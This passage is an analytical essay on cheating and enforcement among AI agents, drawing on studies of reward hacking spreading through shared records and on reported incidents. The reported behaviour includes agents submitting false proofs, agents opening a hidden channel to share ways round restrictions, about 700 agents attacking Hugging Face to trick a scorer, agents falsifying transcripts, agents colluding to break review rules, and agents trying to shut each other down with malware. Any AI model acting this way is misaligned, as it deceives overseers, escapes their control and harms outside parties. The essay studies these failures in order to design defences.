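The threat of zero credit would have been weak even if the organisers had enforced it, because it takes away only what the agent gained by cheating. A quick false proof is therefore worth trying whenever it has any chance of passing. If an agent caught cheating also lost one credit it had earned honestly, the organisers would need to catch at least half of all false proofs to stop cheating from gaining credit on average. Wang and colleagues found the same condition for dishonest votes when one offence is enough for removal.

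Prover-beta examined the library after losing a difficult problem, told three colleagues that "there is no math" in the winning proofs, and demanded that the organisers disqualify the cheats. It then stopped work until they restored the integrity of the contest. Prover-rho confirmed privately that the flaw worked but did not use it. It posted a public warning, filed a bug report and left the simulation. Both whistleblowers gave up their own place in the contest, as a node does in suicide revocation, but no other agent lost its place.

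Another objector, prover-phi, suspected that the organisers had planted the problems to test the agents' alignment. The Next Web calls this guess correct, which conflicts with its account of the study's purpose. Either way, agents that think someone is testing them may behave better than usual, so the behaviour of the 24 whistleblowers may not reflect what agents do in ordinary work. The Next Web also reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, so it is less likely that one unusual agent caused it.

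### Complaints that nobody read

Kumari (2026) points out in *Can AI agents police each other?* that the objectors could not remove a false proof from the library, block another agent, reopen a problem or impose a penalty. They had a feedback channel that they believed reached the organisers directly, but nobody monitored it during the run, and the researchers read the complaints only afterwards.

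A removal vote might not have helped much. To expel a cheat by a majority of all 100 agents, the 24 whistleblowers would have needed 27 of the 62 unaware agents to join them. Under Emergence World's 70 per cent rule, they would have needed 46 of them. If the unaware agents had abstained and only the votes cast had counted, the whistleblowers could have won by 24 to 14, which is 63 per cent and enough for a majority but not for the 70 per cent rule.

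Expelling prover-theta would also have come too late to save the contest, even right after its first false proof. The proof would have stayed in the library for others to copy, and the problem would have stayed locked. Withdrawing the proof and reopening the problem would have helped more than removing the agent.

Neither step needs a vote, because a computer can check for false proofs. Several agents suggested that the organisers use an isolated environment to compare the theorem actually proved with the original statement. If this check were reliable, one complaint would be enough to trigger a correction, just as two contradictory signatures are enough to expel a validator on Ethereum.

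Paglieri and colleagues do not think repairing the checker is enough. They expect a cat-and-mouse game in which cheats are faster and more persistent. In a passage quoted by The Indian Express, they draw on Ostrom's work on shared resources to propose "graduated sanctioning and collective-choice rules". Under collective-choice rules, the agents would help set the rules.

Graduated sanctions would be difficult to time. Suppose an agent lost its credit after the first proven offence, had its submissions put under review after the second, and lost the right to submit after the third. The 14 cheats took 34 problems, an average of 2.4 each, so a typical cheat would have finished before reaching the third sanction. With agents this fast, the first sanction would need to be strong or the response almost immediate.

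The researchers also want agents to keep communication channels that are monitored by people. They argue that agents without an approved channel will create a hidden one. Clark describes a June 2026 case in which OpenAI agents meant to have read-only internet access found a way to write to an obscure German wiki. They left about 18,000 posts there, sharing answers and ways around their restrictions.

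### What agents might do with the power to punish

A stronger remedy would let agents suspend one another or cut off a cheat's computing resources. That could have stopped the false proofs within minutes. But in a race for credit, every agent gains when a rival stops working, so agents would have had a reason to make false accusations. The cheats could also have used this power against the whistleblowers.

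Agents may also attack colleagues that have done nothing wrong. Anderson describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents shared a codebase but had slightly different goals, such as converting it to different programming languages. Each agent was following its own instructions, and the others were in the way. The agents tried to shut each other down, and some escalated to self-replicating malware.

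A narrower power, such as letting an agent dispute a file, would carry less risk. The dispute would hide the file from the library and pause the problem until a check finished. A false dispute would then briefly delay one problem, and the system could count repeated false disputes against the accuser.

### Why an accepted cheat is hard to stop

By the time the whistleblowers protested, the system had already accepted false proofs into the library. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with AI coding agents to test how much such acceptance matters.

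Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which contained a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents had instructions not to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Honest agents submitted correct code or reported the faulty test, while cheating agents wrote code that produced the test's wrong answer. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

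Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When single agents received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated without it. The DeepMind converts had reasoned similarly, treating whatever the checker passed as the real rule.

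Among agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94 per cent also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Some of this gap may come from differences between the problems, because those that tempted agents less were more likely to have a record without cheats. A more controlled experiment planted cheats in the record and found that a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent.

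Other models reacted differently. Seeing one accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17 to 58 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions against ranking the models from these results, because another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

The next table shows how Luna agents responded when the system, a reviewer or an honest teammate objected to the cheat.

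| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| A cheat marked as accepted | 96% |
| The same cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised its author | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat and the same warning | 20% |

The first two rows come from one experiment and the last two from another, and the reviewer had a separate experiment, so the figures are comparable only within each pair.

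A warning worked well if it arrived before the system had accepted the cheat. With one cheater among six teammates in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A warning in the team chat cut cheating sharply, but a warning note that an honest agent placed above its own code in the record made almost no difference.

The DeepMind whistleblowers were in a worse position because their library accepted files automatically, so each false proof was accepted before anyone could object. Vaid recommends that hidden tests run, and warnings reach the team, before a system marks work as accepted.

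The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. One explanation is that the agents could still learn from the record how to pass the test. If so, a group that expels an agent for cheating should also remove that agent's work from its shared files, although Vaid did not test this.

Agents also carried cheating over to new work. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39 per cent against 32 per cent. This gives some support for replacing a suspect agent with a clean copy, as *DynaTrust* does, at least when the shared record is also clean.

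### Twelve networks of 256 agents

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far a cheat could spread. In each network, a planted agent cheated in every round and 64 others always submitted correct code. Each of the remaining 191 agents could see six neighbours' code from the previous round, and the system did not mark any of it as accepted.

On one problem, 11 per cent of agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat. Three rounds later the share was 30 per cent when the honest agents stayed silent, and 12 per cent when they posted warnings. Overall, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without one.

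The cheating had other sources besides the planted cheater, which had six neighbours and so could have directly influenced at most 3 per cent of the 191 agents in the first round. In a separate experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none did when the record was empty. Seeing honest agents fail may therefore have led some agents to cheat, by suggesting that correct code could not pass.

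No agent copied the cheat on a second problem, which accounted for about a third of the submissions in these networks, so whether cheating spreads depends a great deal on the task. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and the rates may be quite different in other kinds of work.

### When the group favours the breach

In the DeepMind run, the agents that knew about the flaw mostly opposed using it. By contrast, the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 had formed a group that supported the breach. OpenAI was testing the agents on hacking exercises, some of which were impossible because of design mistakes. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found one another on an unsanctioned message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

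Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 700 agents took part in the attack. The agents mainly wanted to learn how the exercises' automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90 per cent of them quickly joined in.

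The agents knew that the attack was outside their task. In a message published by OpenAI and quoted in Laurmaa's *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, one agent acknowledged this and then wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues also found that agents were generally inclined to help "peers". Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that another agent reasoned "We should obey collective". It tried to delay but then apparently agreed to an experiment that would make it fail its own task.

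The group had its own rules and ways of enforcing them. Agents used words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to manage shared equipment and avoid interfering with one another. Some acted as recruiters, looking for agents with little budget left and pressing them to risk their own runs for the group. One recruiter appealed to an agent's loyalty to get it to help others cheat, asking it to "please honor commit".

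At least one agent refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious. But Anderson, writing the day Wijk and colleagues published their report, knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the group. He suggests that the board attracted agents that were already looking for ways to cheat, because others would probably not have found it. The 90 per cent therefore covers only the agents on the board, not the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. OpenAI also believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent made them more willing to defer to others.

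Agents' statements about their peers may be a poor measure of how much those peers influence them. Laurmaa, an engineer at the security company Check Point, asked an agent to write a report that required a file in a forbidden folder, while ten scripted teammates posted updates on a shared board. When teammates argued for opening the folder, the agent broke the rule less often, in 9 to 17 per cent of runs instead of 33. When teammates first promised to obey and then reported that they had opened it, violations rose from 44 per cent with no reversals to 98 per cent with eight. In more than 400 violations that followed a reversal, the agent never named a teammate as a reason. Check Point has a commercial interest in this result because it sells products to control agents, but the comparison shows why a group should not rely on an agent's own explanation.

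### A removal vote in a group of rule-breakers

A removal vote enforces whatever rule the voters support, which may not be the rule they were given. Like the infiltrators in the purchasing team, cheating agents with enough votes can expel any honest member who objects.

At least 480 of the 533 agents at Hugging Face joined the attack. Under a 70 per cent rule, an expulsion would have taken 374 votes, so only the attackers would have had enough votes to expel anyone, and they could have expelled every agent that refused. The agent that considered the attack malicious would have looked like the disloyal member. There is no evidence that the others would have wanted to expel it, but an agent that threatened to alert OpenAI would have given them a reason.

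The vote therefore has to come early. In Vaid's networks, cheating reached 30 per cent within four rounds if honest agents stayed silent. In a group where 30 per cent cheat, a motion that requires 70 per cent support can pass only if every honest member votes for it. A failed vote could increase cheating, because members might conclude that the group accepts it. Nobody has tested this, but in Vaid's experiments a single label of acceptance was enough to make most agents copy a cheat.

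Having agents check one another does not solve the problem if they all gain from breaking the rule. Rzeczpospolita's *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę*, a Polish newspaper article, describes an experiment by Shi, Zhang and Yang in which pairs of agents judged each other's work. The rules allowed an agent to approve work only after seeing the complete log, but a limit on message length made sending it impossible. The pair earned a bonus for each correct verdict. In 94 per cent of the ten-task sequences, the two agents came to approve work against the rule.

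Some pairs openly agreed to do this. In others, one agent broke the rule first and the other followed, or both broke it without discussing it. Between 85 and 94 per cent of the work was correct, so these agents were often right about the result despite ignoring the procedure. Still, neither agent in such a pair would have had much reason to report the other, and a vote between them would have protected both.

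The collective rule-making that Paglieri and colleagues propose has a similar weakness, because a majority that prefers to cheat could change the rules to permit it. The agents could decide how to share a library or how long a suspension should last, but the organisers would have to prevent them from changing the ban on false proofs.

Someone outside the group would also need to be able to act on a single complaint. DeepMind's feedback channel could have allowed this if anyone had been reading it, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how many agents defend it. But an outside judge needs records that the group cannot alter. At Hugging Face, agents aimed to make their cheating look legitimate to the scorer, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues examined contained actions the agents had falsified.
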